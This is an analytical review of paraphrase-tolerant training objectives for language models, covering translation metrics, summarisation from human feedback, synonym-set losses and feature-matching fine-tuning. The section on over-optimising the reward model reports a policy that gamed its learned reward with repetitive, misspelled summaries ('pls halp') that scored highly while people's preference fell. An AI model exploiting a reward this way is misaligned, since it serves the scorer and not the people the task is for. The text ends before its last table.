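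SimiLe's encoder stayed fixed while the translation model changed, so the model could continue to exploit any weakness in the encoder. The encoder was trained mainly on film and television subtitles, ignored word order and did not receive the source sentence as input. Current reward models and judges do not have the last two weaknesses, because they process the prompt and the output as ordered text. Soft alignment objectives, a later way of adapting translation models, still assign credit based on embedding similarity. A more capable scorer can also have errors that a model learns to exploit, as the title of *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* indicates for a learned metric.

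Most of the evidence came from automatic metrics that compare an output with a single reference, often the same metric that training had optimised or a closely related one. Even the translators who rated SimiLe's outputs judged them against the reference. Pairwise preferences don't require a reference, so they can be used to test even an old metric independently, as Chang and colleagues did when they used BLEU as a reward for modern models.

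## Summarisation: human preference against likelihood and ROUGE

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to write summaries that people preferred, using a reward that did not depend on a reference summary, whereas translation researchers looked for better ways to compare an output with a reference. They objected that the exact-token loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. They treated summarisation as a low-risk case of a wider alignment problem, since more capable systems could make mistakes that are harder to notice and more harmful.

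In one Reddit post from the test set, a woman with two jobs writes that she forgot to give one boss her schedule for the other job and so got no shifts that week. A model fine-tuned on reference summaries wrote "now I have been scheduled for the wrong week", which is false. A model of the same size trained on human preferences correctly wrote "so I was not scheduled this week", which is close to what the poster's own summary says. The exact-token loss used in fine-tuning has no term for whether a summary is true.

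Stiennon and colleagues also objected that the loss teaches a model to imitate bad references as well as good ones, and that a model trained on human text may make mistakes when it has to continue text it generated itself. Preference training addresses all of these problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them matters.

### Replacing the reference with comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". From about 3 million such posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169, mostly about relationships, whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries for one epoch with the exact-token loss. These supervised models were both the baselines and the starting point for preference training.

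About 80 contractors, according to OpenAI, then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Their instructions ranked the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, and style last. The instructions did not list resemblance to the poster's own summary as a criterion. The summaries compared included references and outputs from supervised models and earlier preference-trained policies. The published set contains 64,832 comparisons. Such judgments are noisy, and on one subset raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

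The reward model learns from the comparisons with the pairwise loss described earlier. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO derives, then trains the policy to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty, whose weight β was 0.05 in the main runs. PPO clips its updates much as GRPO does, but it compares each reward with a separate value model's estimate instead of a group average. This stage needs no reference summaries, so it could also use posts whose summaries had failed the filter.

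The references still had some influence, because the KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from a model trained to imitate them. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its supervised starting point. A typical summary was therefore about a million times (e¹⁴) more probable under the policy than under the supervised model, or about 1.3 times per token for a summary of 48 tokens. The penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. To offset it, a new summary needed a reward 0.7 higher, so the reward model had to predict that people would choose it σ(0.7), or 67%, of the time.

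### What the raters preferred

In the main test, raters compared each model's summaries with the posters' own, so a score of 50% means raters liked both equally. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. The preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 70%.

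Part of this lead came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from which two models wrote the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal. The larger model's score fell from 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

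Raters also scored individual summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. The preference-trained models also did better on accuracy, coherence and, most of all, coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes).

The evaluators seem to have come from the same pool as the people who made the training comparisons, so the preference-trained models had learned these raters' tastes, while the supervised models had learned only from Reddit users. This weakens the comparison somewhat, although what the models learned was not specific to Reddit. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training, the larger preference-trained model averaged 5.25 on the seven-point scale, and its supervised counterpart averaged 4.41. A model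 of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries averaged 5.40, and its summaries were about 70% longer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the Reddit experiments openly with Pythia, a different family of models, and again found large gains that increased with model size.

### Predicting human choices

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well other signals predict what people prefer. They took pairs of summaries that one model had written for the same post and counted how often each signal favoured the summary a rater had chosen, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

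| Signal | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log-probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Length (longer is better) | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

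The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did. ROUGE weakly predicted raters' preferences among the supervised models' summaries and did not predict them among better summaries. The log-probability row shows the results of choosing between outputs with the exact-token objective itself, which did no better. Length again explains part of this failure, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. Raters tended to favour the longer summary, but the supervised models' log-probability favoured it in only 26% to 30% of pairs.

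Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE as a target by sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller supervised model and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of samples grew, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model to choose. Word overlap may still work as a reward in other settings, since Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that BLEU can rival reward models.

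The reward model was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the roles of the people in a summary were reversed, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Word-overlap scores barely change after such a reversal, and the encoder behind SimiLe, which ignores word order, could fail to distinguish the two versions. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and human evaluators preferred it 84% of the time. None of these tests used a faithful paraphrase, so they don't show whether the score stays the same when only the wording changes.

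In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) had already found that ROUGE correlates only weakly with human ratings of individual summaries. The ratings covered 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, and five crowd workers rated each summary. The rank correlation with these ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29 for four versions of ROUGE, and between 0.26 and 0.32 for BLEU. Embedding similarity to the reference summary, which should be more tolerant of paraphrase, reached only 0.31 to 0.33. For each metric, more than half of the summaries with good scores were not good according to the human ratings.

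Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward on the ratings themselves, using only the article and the summary as inputs, and its scores had a correlation of 0.505 with the ratings. Reaching that figure required a strong encoder (BERT) as well as human ratings, because the same design with weaker encoders reached only 0.32 to 0.35. Judging a summary against its article thus worked much better than judging it against a reference, and allowing for paraphrase of the reference hardly helped.

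Finally, they trained an existing summariser with either ROUGE or the learned reward. In a small test, three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the version with the learned reward got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version for 15%. In this system, reinforcement learning only trains the part that selects sentences from the article. A separate network, trained with the exact-token loss, rewords them in both versions. The gain therefore came from choosing better content and repeating less of it, not from freedom of wording. The rewording network still made the kind of error that Stiennon and colleagues complained about. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, and the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

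### What caused the gain

The OpenAI experiments show that training on preferences beats imitating these particular references, but not that tolerance of paraphrase was the reason. Some tolerance was necessary, since no model could beat the references if only the references' words counted. But the largest gain was in coverage, which concerns what a summary includes rather than how it is worded. The supervised models had also seen each reference only once, among more than 100,000 others, so they had little opportunity to memorise one wording per post.

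The quality of the references is at least as plausible an explanation. Reddit users write their summaries quickly and for their own purposes, and even professional references can be poor. For the news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitates such references learns to make up facts, and a paraphrase-tolerant loss on the same references would still teach it to do so, in more varied words.

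The obvious control would have been to have raters spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, then fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this comparison, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Training on better summaries could have narrowed the gap considerably, since Hou and colleagues later closed a similar gap in mathematics by changing only the data. A test of tolerance itself would have to keep the references fixed and vary only whether the objective accepts other wordings.

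### Whether reinforcement learning was necessary

Invented facts don't explain why the remedy should be reinforcement learning. If the fault is a single word, such as "Canada" in "Paris, the capital of Canada", a rater could mark that token and training could lower its probability directly. A comparison of two whole summaries doesn't record where the fault is, so reinforcement learning has to recover that information. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict the next token, and its samples were already impressive, so it isn't clear that good text requires an objective over whole outputs.

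One reply is that another model would still have to predict marks for texts that raters haven't marked. Training on that model's scores would amount to reinforcement learning with a horizon of one token, where the horizon is the number of steps over which training must assign credit. The proposal would make credit assignment easier but would still need a learned reward. It also works badly for omissions, because a summary that leaves out the main point may contain no wrong words for a rater to mark, and preference training helped most with coverage.

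The experiments suggest that the reward model mattered more than the algorithm. Best-of-N, the sampling procedure used in the ROUGE test, involves no further training of the policy. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, raters judged their summaries similar in quality. The methods differ mostly in when they need extra computation. Best-of-N has to generate N summaries for each request, while PPO needs extra computation only during training, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

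DPO later made it possible to train on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning, which is close to the alternative suggested in the objection. The strongest results have still come from the two-stage method of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, although in theory DPO should lose nothing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model cannot contain more information than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none. Of the explanations they examined for the two-stage method's advantage, they found most support for one based on the gap between producing a good output and recognising one. Where recognising is easier, a fairly simple reward model can capture the preferences, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for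 some simple reward model. This explanation would apply to summaries if they are easier to judge than to write, and it does not depend on tolerance of paraphrase.

### Optimising the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgment. OpenAI notes that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring text unlike almost all of the reference set.

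In the most extreme published examples, the policy was about 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7B model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a work computer used much the same formula, including the misspellings, and ended in pleas such as "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

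No reference contained this formula and the reward did not require any particular wording, but the policy converged on it because the reward model happened to score it highly. Removing the reference therefore does not guarantee varied wording, since errors in a learned reward can favour one phrasing just as strongly. The final reward model had a similar but milder bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

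## Next-token prediction with sets of synonyms

Preference training scores whole outputs, so it needs human comparisons and usually a reward model. Two related 2026 papers, both led from Stanford University, instead changed the loss on single words. In January, Iyer and colleagues replaced the one correct noun at a given point in a text with a set of nouns that could fit there. In March, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) extended the idea to verbs and adjectives in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, which they later revised and expanded as *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. Both groups call such a set a concept.

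This kind of training needs no rollouts, because the model makes its usual predictions and only the loss changes. However, it accepts substitutes only one word at a time. The loss can give credit for "Mom" in place of "mother", but not for "It's Paris" in place of "Paris".

### Building the sets

Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific papers and abstracts of New York Times articles, all published after the model's release. For each noun they collected synonyms and, separately, hypernyms, which are more general words, such as "dessert" for "cake". In one version they took the words from WordNet, a dictionary database, regardless of the sentence. In the other, they gave the whole sentence to the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which proposed the words.

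Zhang and colleagues took synonyms from the model's own predictions rather than from a dictionary. They looked for synonyms only for nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single whole tokens. These "content words" make up about 24% of the text. For each one, they took the model's 100 most likely next tokens and removed fragments of words. They filtered the remaining candidates in two ways. In one, they kept up to ten candidates whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original word's. In the other, they prompted an instruction-tuned model to pick the candidates that could replace the word in that text.

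On C4, a large collection of web pages, the cosine filter produced sets of six to eight words on average and found at least one synonym for 84% to 97% of content words. Prompting produced sets of two to seven words, and its results varied more between models. The smallest Falcon model returned an empty list for about two thirds of the words. With either filter, every candidate is a word to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability, so the sets can't teach it synonyms it had assigned a very low one.

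### The mean loss and the sum loss

Iyer and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the n words t in a set:

mean loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(t)

Zhang and colleagues add the probabilities first and then take the logarithm:

sum loss = −log Σ p(t)

The formulas look alike but have quite different effects. Model A from the earlier calculation gives "mother" a probability of 0.30, "mom" 0.60 and "father" 0.10. If the set contains "mother" and "mom", one full gradient step on the logits has these results:

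| | mother (reference) | mom | father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Gradient, exact-token loss | −0.70 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Gradient, mean loss | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Gradient, sum loss | −0.033 | −0.067 | +0.10 |
| Probability after, exact-token loss | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Probability after, mean loss | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Probability after, sum loss | 0.298 | 0.616 | 0.087 |

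The mean loss is the exact-token loss with half the target on "mother" and half on "mom". It is lowest when each word has a probability of 0.5. "Mom" is already above that, so its logit still goes down, but much less than under the exact-token loss. Semantic label smoothing in translation similarly spread the target over whole sentences, but it gave the reference much more weight than its neighbours.

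The sum loss depends only on the set's total probability P, which is 0.90 here, so it would be the same if the two words had 0.45 each, or 0.89 and 0.01. For a word in the set, the gradient is p(t) × (1 − 1/P). This is never positive, so the loss no longer pushes "mom" down. But the gradient is proportional to the word's current probability, so "mom" gets twice the upward push of "mother". Although "mother" is the reference, one step slightly lowers its probability. If small steps continued on this example alone until the set had 99% of the probability, "mom" would have about 0.79 and "mother" 0.20.

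The sum loss allows an even spread of probability across the words in a set but does nothing to produce one, and it tends to favor whichever word is already most probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore misdescribe the gradient when they write that their loss encourages the model to distribute probability across several wordings. The mean loss does produce an even spread, because it equals the sum loss plus a term that is smallest when all the words in the set have equal shares. For model A, the sum loss is 0.105 and the added term is 0.752.

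The exact-token loss preserves the proportions in which people use the words when the corpus is varied, but neither the mean loss nor the sum loss does. The mean loss leads to equal shares whichever words writers prefer. The sum loss is the same however the total probability is divided among the synonyms, but training with it shifts probability towards the synonym the model already rates most likely.

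The losses also differ in how a mistake in the set affects training. Suppose the set contains a third word that doesn't fit the sentence and has a probability of 0.001. The mean loss gives that word a target of one third, so its gradient is −0.332, the largest in magnitude of any word. With the sum loss, its gradient is about −0.0001. The sum loss is therefore much safer with unreliable sets, as long as the model already assigns the wrong words low probabilities.

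Zhang and colleagues mix the sum loss with the ordinary one:

L = (1 − λ) × exact-token loss + λ × sum loss

At λ = 0.5, the gradient on "mom" in model A would be +0.27 instead of +0.60, so the penalty on the paraphrase would shrink but not disappear. Only λ = 1 removes it, but then the other words in the text, such as "the" and "of", contribute nothing to training. The sum loss also switches off when a set already has more than 60% of the probability. Model A would be over that limit, but fewer than 1% of cases in the March experiments were. So most training took place on sets with less probability, where the tendency to favour the leading word is stronger.

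### Uneven results with nouns

Iyer and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary exact-token loss and augmenting the data, with one copy of a sentence for each word in the set. They trained 32 concept models, covering every combination of the two procedures (mean loss or augmented data), synonyms or hypernyms, two sources of words and four training sets. They compared these with eight models trained on repeated copies of the original sentences. They then briefly fine-tuned all the models on each of seven classification tasks, such as detecting spam or naming a logical fallacy.

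Their table doesn't support their conclusion that the concept-trained models were consistently better than all the token-trained ones. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence entails another, the best token-trained model got 87.2% and the best concept-trained model 85.5%. On hate speech, a token-trained model matched the best concept-trained one at 90.5%. The concept-trained models did lead on GLUE, another test of language understanding (85.7% against 83.4%), and slightly on fake news (71.8% against 71.3%). But these figures compare the best of 32 models with the best of eight, which favours the larger group when scores vary by chance.

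The scores varied widely. One variant got 84.3% on GLUE after training on YouTube comments and 33.7% after training on a mixture of all the sources. A model that always gave the same answer on this three-way test would also get 33.7%, as did the original Llama model after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lasted only 100 steps with a small batch, so some models may not have learned the task.

In an earlier anonymous submission of the paper, Iyer and colleagues reported 86.6% on GLUE for the fine-tuned original model, higher than any concept-trained model's score in either version. They concluded then that all the fine-tuned models performed similarly, with the token-trained ones slightly ahead on GLUE and SNLI. The later claim of a consistent advantage for concept-trained models seems to be due in good part to weaker baselines. In the published table, two models trained on hypernyms from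 different sources also have identical scores to four decimal places on six of the seven tasks, so some entries may be errors.

The results are clearer on ordinary perplexity, where the mean loss did worse than token training. On the mixed test set, models trained with the mean loss on synonyms had a perplexity of 2,717, compared with 123 for the corresponding token-trained model. With hypernyms, the mean-loss models had perplexities of 228 and 244, compared with 63 for the token-trained model. Augmented data did much better, and with hypernyms from the prompted model it gave a perplexity of 55.5, the lowest of any model on that set.

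This difference is odd, because the two procedures are nearly the same at the noun. Training on one copy of the sentence per synonym, each with the exact-token loss, gives the same average gradient there as the mean loss. The damage probably had another cause, perhaps that the mean loss as written has no term for the other words in the sentence. If so, the results are weak evidence against spreading the target over synonyms, but they don't support the new loss either, since ordinary training on reworded data worked better.

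Iyer and colleagues also report that concept-trained models were more robust to new kinds of text. They divided a model's perplexity on a new domain by that of a similar model trained on that domain, scoring each concept-trained model with its own objective. A model can look robust on this ratio by being equally poor on every domain. One model trained on news with the hypernym loss had a ratio of 1.02 on YouTube comments, but its ordinary perplexity there was 498, against 92 for the token-trained model.

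### Similarity ratings, knowledge questions and perplexity

The revised study by Zhang and colleagues is larger and has much better controls. It covers nine base models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, three each from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. Each model trained on 8,000 sequences of up to 256 tokens, a total of about 2 million tokens. The comparisons include the base model without further training, ordinary training on the same text, training with random words in place of synonyms, and ordinary training on data augmented with synonyms. Another control keeps the exact-token loss but gives content words more weight.

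The main measure is agreement with human ratings of how similar two texts are. The model's similarity score for two texts is the cosine between the averages of their final-layer vectors. The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and the human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over nine datasets, for four of the models trained on C4 with the cosine filter. The last two columns give the correlations after contrastive fine-tuning, which directly trains a model to bring a sentence's vector closer to the vector of a sentence it entails and further from the vector of one it contradicts.

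| Model | No further training | Exact-token loss | Synonym sets | Random sets | Exact-token loss, then contrastive | Synonym sets, then contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 80.2 |

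Training with synonym sets beat ordinary training in all nine models, by about 0.5 to 4.3 points on C4. Random sets made results much worse, so the words in the sets clearly matter, though their exact contents seem to matter less. The smallest Falcon model reached a correlation of 54.8 with prompted synonyms, which covered only 35% of its content words, and 55.1 with the cosine filter, which covered nearly all of them. Applying the sum loss to a single word per sequence worked about as well as applying it to all of them, and a quarter of the data was enough.

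A model that learned the synonyms one by one should need more examples than that. More likely, training changed the overall arrangement of the model's vectors. The March experiments fit this explanation. Synonyms ended up no closer together than in the baseline models, but the vectors of different concepts moved further apart.

The concept-trained models also had lower perplexity on content words than ordinarily trained models, though their perplexity over all words was 1 to 2 points higher. Zhang and colleagues call the lower perplexity a benefit of learning concepts, but their reweighted control suggests that extra weight on content words is enough to produce it. They chose the control whose overall perplexity was closest to the concept-trained model's. It used no synonyms and gave content words five times the normal weight, and its perplexity on those words was even lower. However, it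 agreed less well with the similarity ratings, so the extra weight does not explain why the concept-trained models agreed better with them.

On three science benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), the concept-trained models did slightly better than all the baselines. On three commonsense benchmarks, they only matched the best baseline. Holtzman and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they corrected for competition between wordings, which helped greatly on OpenBookQA but hurt on HellaSwag, one of the commonsense benchmarks. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a change in how a model rates particular answer strings can raise its multiple-choice score without any change in the model's knowledge.

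### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

A follow-up from October gives another reason for caution about the knowledge questions. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, built a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts for use with any model. Shani is also an author of both earlier papers. Several sources propose synonyms for a word in a sentence, and a judge removes those that would change its meaning. Training then divides each token's probability equally among the concepts to which the token belongs, and compares the result with a target distribution over concepts:

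−Σ q(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the model's probability for concept c, and q(c) is the target, which comes from the observed word and its approved synonyms. The formula reduces to the mean loss when every word is its own concept and the target is the same for each word in the set, and to the sum loss when the whole set is one concept with a target of 1.

In one training text, the words "practice the following sun" precede "safety", and the smallest Llama model assigns "safety" and "protection" probabilities of about 32% each. The exact-token loss would push the logit for "protection" down by 0.32. The concept loss initially pushes it up by 0.02 and pushes the logit for "safety" up by 0.19. The full objective also includes the exact-token loss and a penalty for drifting from the original model. After 50,000 steps, the model assigned 42% to "protection" and 26% to "safety", making a paraphrase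 more likely than the word in the training text.

Zheng and Shani found that, across nine models, training with synonym sets gave approved synonyms two to three times as much probability as ordinary training did. For the smallest Llama model, the synonyms' typical combined probability was 0.46%, compared with 0.22% after ordinary training. This is direct evidence that the loss raises the probability of paraphrases on new text, although the same judge approved the synonyms used in training and testing. Scores on science questions were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than after ordinary training. Commonsense scores were again about the same, and overall perplexity was somewhat worse.

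The synonym loss applies to only about 0.2% of positions but has a weight of 0.6 in the total, so each of those positions counts roughly 250 to 400 times as much as an ordinary position in the exact-token loss. Zheng and Shani also tried putting the extra weight on the observed word alone, with no credit for synonyms. The synonyms then had lower probability and overall perplexity was higher, but performance on the downstream tasks was comparable. Emphasis on a few informative words could therefore account for most of the gain on science questions. This could also be true of the earlier study, which compared against reweighting only on similarity and perplexity.

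### Related words and more general words

These calculations assume that the words in a set mean the same thing, but "cake" and "pie" in the example from Iyer and colleagues do not. Suppose a text says that someone baked a cake, and the model gives "cake" a probability of 0.1, "pie" 0.4 and all other words 0.5. If the set is "cake" and "pie", the sum loss has a gradient of −0.1 on "cake" and −0.4 on "pie", so the update raises the wrong word four times as strongly as the right one. The exact-token loss would instead push "pie" down, with a gradient of 0.4. With the mean loss, the gradients are −0.4 on "cake" and −0.1 on "pie", which favours "cake" at first but leads to equal probabilities for the two words. A set whose words differ in meaning can therefore leave a factual mistake uncorrected or even reinforce it.

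In another example, the models had to continue the words "This word has appeared in 53". The token-trained model's five best guesses were all forms of "articles". The concept-trained models divided the probability among "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases", which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign of broader conceptual understanding. All four nouns are plausible, and a model may be right to be uncertain, but they aren't paraphrases of one another, since a word that has appeared in 53 episodes need not have appeared in 53 articles.

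Better filters reduce the problem but don't solve it. Words such as "rise" and "fall" fit the same sentences about prices and may have similar vectors, so a cosine threshold can let through a word with the opposite meaning. Prompting a model for words that could replace the original is closer to a test of equivalence, but it depends on the model's judgment. In the "sun safety" example, the judge that Zheng and Shani used rejected "security" but accepted "care" and "prevention", although "sun prevention" hardly means the same as "sun safety".

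Hypernyms such as "dessert" fail the test of equivalence because a specific word entails its hypernym but not the reverse, so giving a model credit for them could teach it to be vague. The low perplexity of the models trained on hypernym-augmented data doesn't rule this out, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how specific its own answers are.

### Similarity ratings and what users want

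In the title *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, "human-aligned" refers to alignment with human ratings of similarity, a much narrower matter than whether a system behaves as people intend. Raters for MEN, one of the datasets in the March version, received no instruction to distinguish similarity from relatedness, so "wheels" and "car" can get a high rating. A model could improve its score on MEN by treating related words as close, the same error that leads to loose sets. SimLex-999 is a better test of equivalent meaning because it measures only synonymy. Two of the three models in the March version did better on SimLex-999 when training kept some exact-token loss (λ = 0.75) than when it kept none.

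Zhang and colleagues trained only base models, with no instruction tuning, and did not examine freely generated text. Iyer and colleagues tested only classification. Neither group had people judge whether an answer was what they had asked for. Zheng and Shani used instruction-tuned models, but their main tests relied on the probabilities of given answers and on classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors. Human comparisons of outputs, as in the summarisation work, would be more relevant.

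They should also come after the developer's usual further training, which may erase the difference. This happened with contrastive fine-tuning, which raised the similarity correlations on C4 from around 50 to around 80 and left the differently trained versions of each model, even those trained on random synonyms, within 0.9 points of one another. It is unknown whether instruction tuning or preference training would have the same effect.

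## Scoring whole continuations by meaning

Sets of synonyms can't capture that "I received a call from my mother" and "my mom rang" report the same event. To give credit for such a paraphrase, training has to score a stretch of text that the model has generated. Preference training does this with human comparisons. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to replace those comparisons by scoring the generated text against the true continuation of an existing text.

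### Matching average features

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compares vectors instead of words. For a given context, let φ(y) be the vector of features that a network computes for a completion y. EBFT minimises

‖ average φ over the policy's completions − average φ over reference completions ‖²

averaged over contexts. A training text usually has only one continuation per context, so the second average is unknown. Using the one reference in its place adds a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the gradient stays the same.

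The features come from a copy of the model frozen before fine-tuning. The copy processes the context and the completion together. EBFT takes its activations at the last token from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network, scales each vector to length 1 and joins them. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because they expect middle layers to carry meaning and structure, and the final layers to specialise in predicting the next token. Unlike SimiLe's encoder, the copy was not trained on paraphrases.

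Each completion ŷ earns the reward

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·m

where y is the reference and m is the policy's average feature vector. The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to what the policy already tends to produce.

Suppose the context is "This morning", the reference is "my mother called", and there are two features, one for what happened and one for formality. The reference's vector is (1, 0). The policy can produce only three completions, each with probability 1/3, so m is (0.53, 0.33) and the loss is 0.33.

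| Completion | Features | φ(ŷ)·φ(y) | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I received a call from my mother | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.35 | +0.07 |
| my mom rang | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.15 | +0.87 |
| the minister resigned | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.67 | −0.94 |

The two paraphrases are equally close to the reference, but the informal one gets a higher reward because the policy's average is too formal. If training removed the third completion and split its probability equally between the paraphrases, the average would be (0.8, 0) and the loss 0.04. If only one paraphrase were left, the loss would be 0.40. Among these completions, then, the objective favours a mixture of wordings, whereas rewarding only similarity to the reference would not.

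However, this averaging can hide mistakes, because the average can match even when no single output is right. If the second feature recorded the time of the call, one completion that put it an hour early and one that put it an hour late would also average to (0.8, 0). The loss would again be 0.04, although both completions are false.

The objective is also less tolerant of paraphrase than it appears. All the feature vectors have the same length, and an average of different vectors is always shorter, so with one reference for a context, the loss can reach zero only if every completion has exactly the reference's features. Jelassi and colleagues point out that if the features are rich enough, the objective has the same optimum as the exact-token loss, namely the distribution of the data. They see this as a strength, because a policy could not then satisfy the objective by matching only some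 statistics. But features that rich would also distinguish "mother" from "mom". EBFT's tolerance therefore comes from partial credit during training and from differences the features miss.

### Short rollouts from nested prefixes

One update starts from a single training text and works as follows:

1. EBFT cuts the text at regular intervals. Each prefix becomes a prompt and the next few tokens become its reference. In a text of 12 tokens with cuts every four, tokens 1–4 are the prompt for tokens 5–8, and tokens 1–8 are the prompt for tokens 9–12.
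2. The policy generates four completions for every prompt, each as long as the reference. A special attention mask hides the other completions and the rest of the text from each completion, so the model can extend all the prompts at once.
3. The frozen copy turns the completions and the references into feature vectors, which give the rewards.
4. The update raises the log-probability of a completion if its reward is above a baseline computed from the other three, and lowers it otherwise.

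For code, the interval and the completion are both eight tokens long, so a text of 1,024 tokens yields 127 prompts. For translation, the completion is four tokens long and the interval is two. Some runs add the exact-token loss with a small weight.

Eight-token completions leave little room for paraphrase. They are too short to reward a version that moves a clause from the end of a long sentence to the beginning. Each prompt is also copied from the training text, so the policy returns to the reference's wording every few tokens. Jelassi and colleagues criticise the exact-token loss partly because the model never practises continuing its own text, but EBFT lets it do so only in very short stretches. Still, they found that features also matched better on much longer completions.

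Before computing rewards, EBFT rescales the features so that a few correlated ones do not dominate, a step called whitening. It estimates the scale from only four completions with thousands of features each. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, as a result, whitening makes any two different feature vectors perpendicular, however close they were before. The penalty for similarity to the policy's other outputs then applies only to exact repeats. The first part of the reward becomes a kind of regression, which finds the weighted sum of the completions' vectors nearest to the reference's vector. A completion's reward is proportional to its weight in that sum.

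If one completion reproduces the reference exactly, it gets a weight of 1 and all different completions get 0, so a faithful paraphrase gets no more reward than nonsense, just as with an exact-match reward. This can't be very rare in code, because, judging by the validation loss, an eight-token reference typically has a probability of a few percent under the original model, and sampling at a temperature of 0.6 favours likely text further.

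A paraphrase can receive a lower reward than an unrelated completion. Suppose the reference has the vector (1, 0), a close paraphrase has (0.96, 0.28) and a looser one has (0.8, 0.6). The reference's vector equals 1.70 times the close paraphrase's vector minus 0.80 times the looser one's, and the published formula scales these weights to rewards of 1.81 for the close paraphrase and −0.85 for the looser one. An unrelated completion at right angles to all of these vectors would receive 0. Jelassi and colleagues do not report how often this happens in training.

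### Results on code and translation

For coding, Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on either 100,000 programming questions with solutions or 40,000 samples of raw Python code. For translation, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 sentence pairs. They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each output. For the programming questions, the program ran unit tests. For translation, the reward was BLEU, which does not verify that a translation is correct. They could not use RLVR on the raw code because it had no tests.

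The table gives each method's best results. Code accuracy is the average percentage of test problems that the model solved with its most probable answer. COMET is a metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. The loss is the exact-token loss on held-out data.

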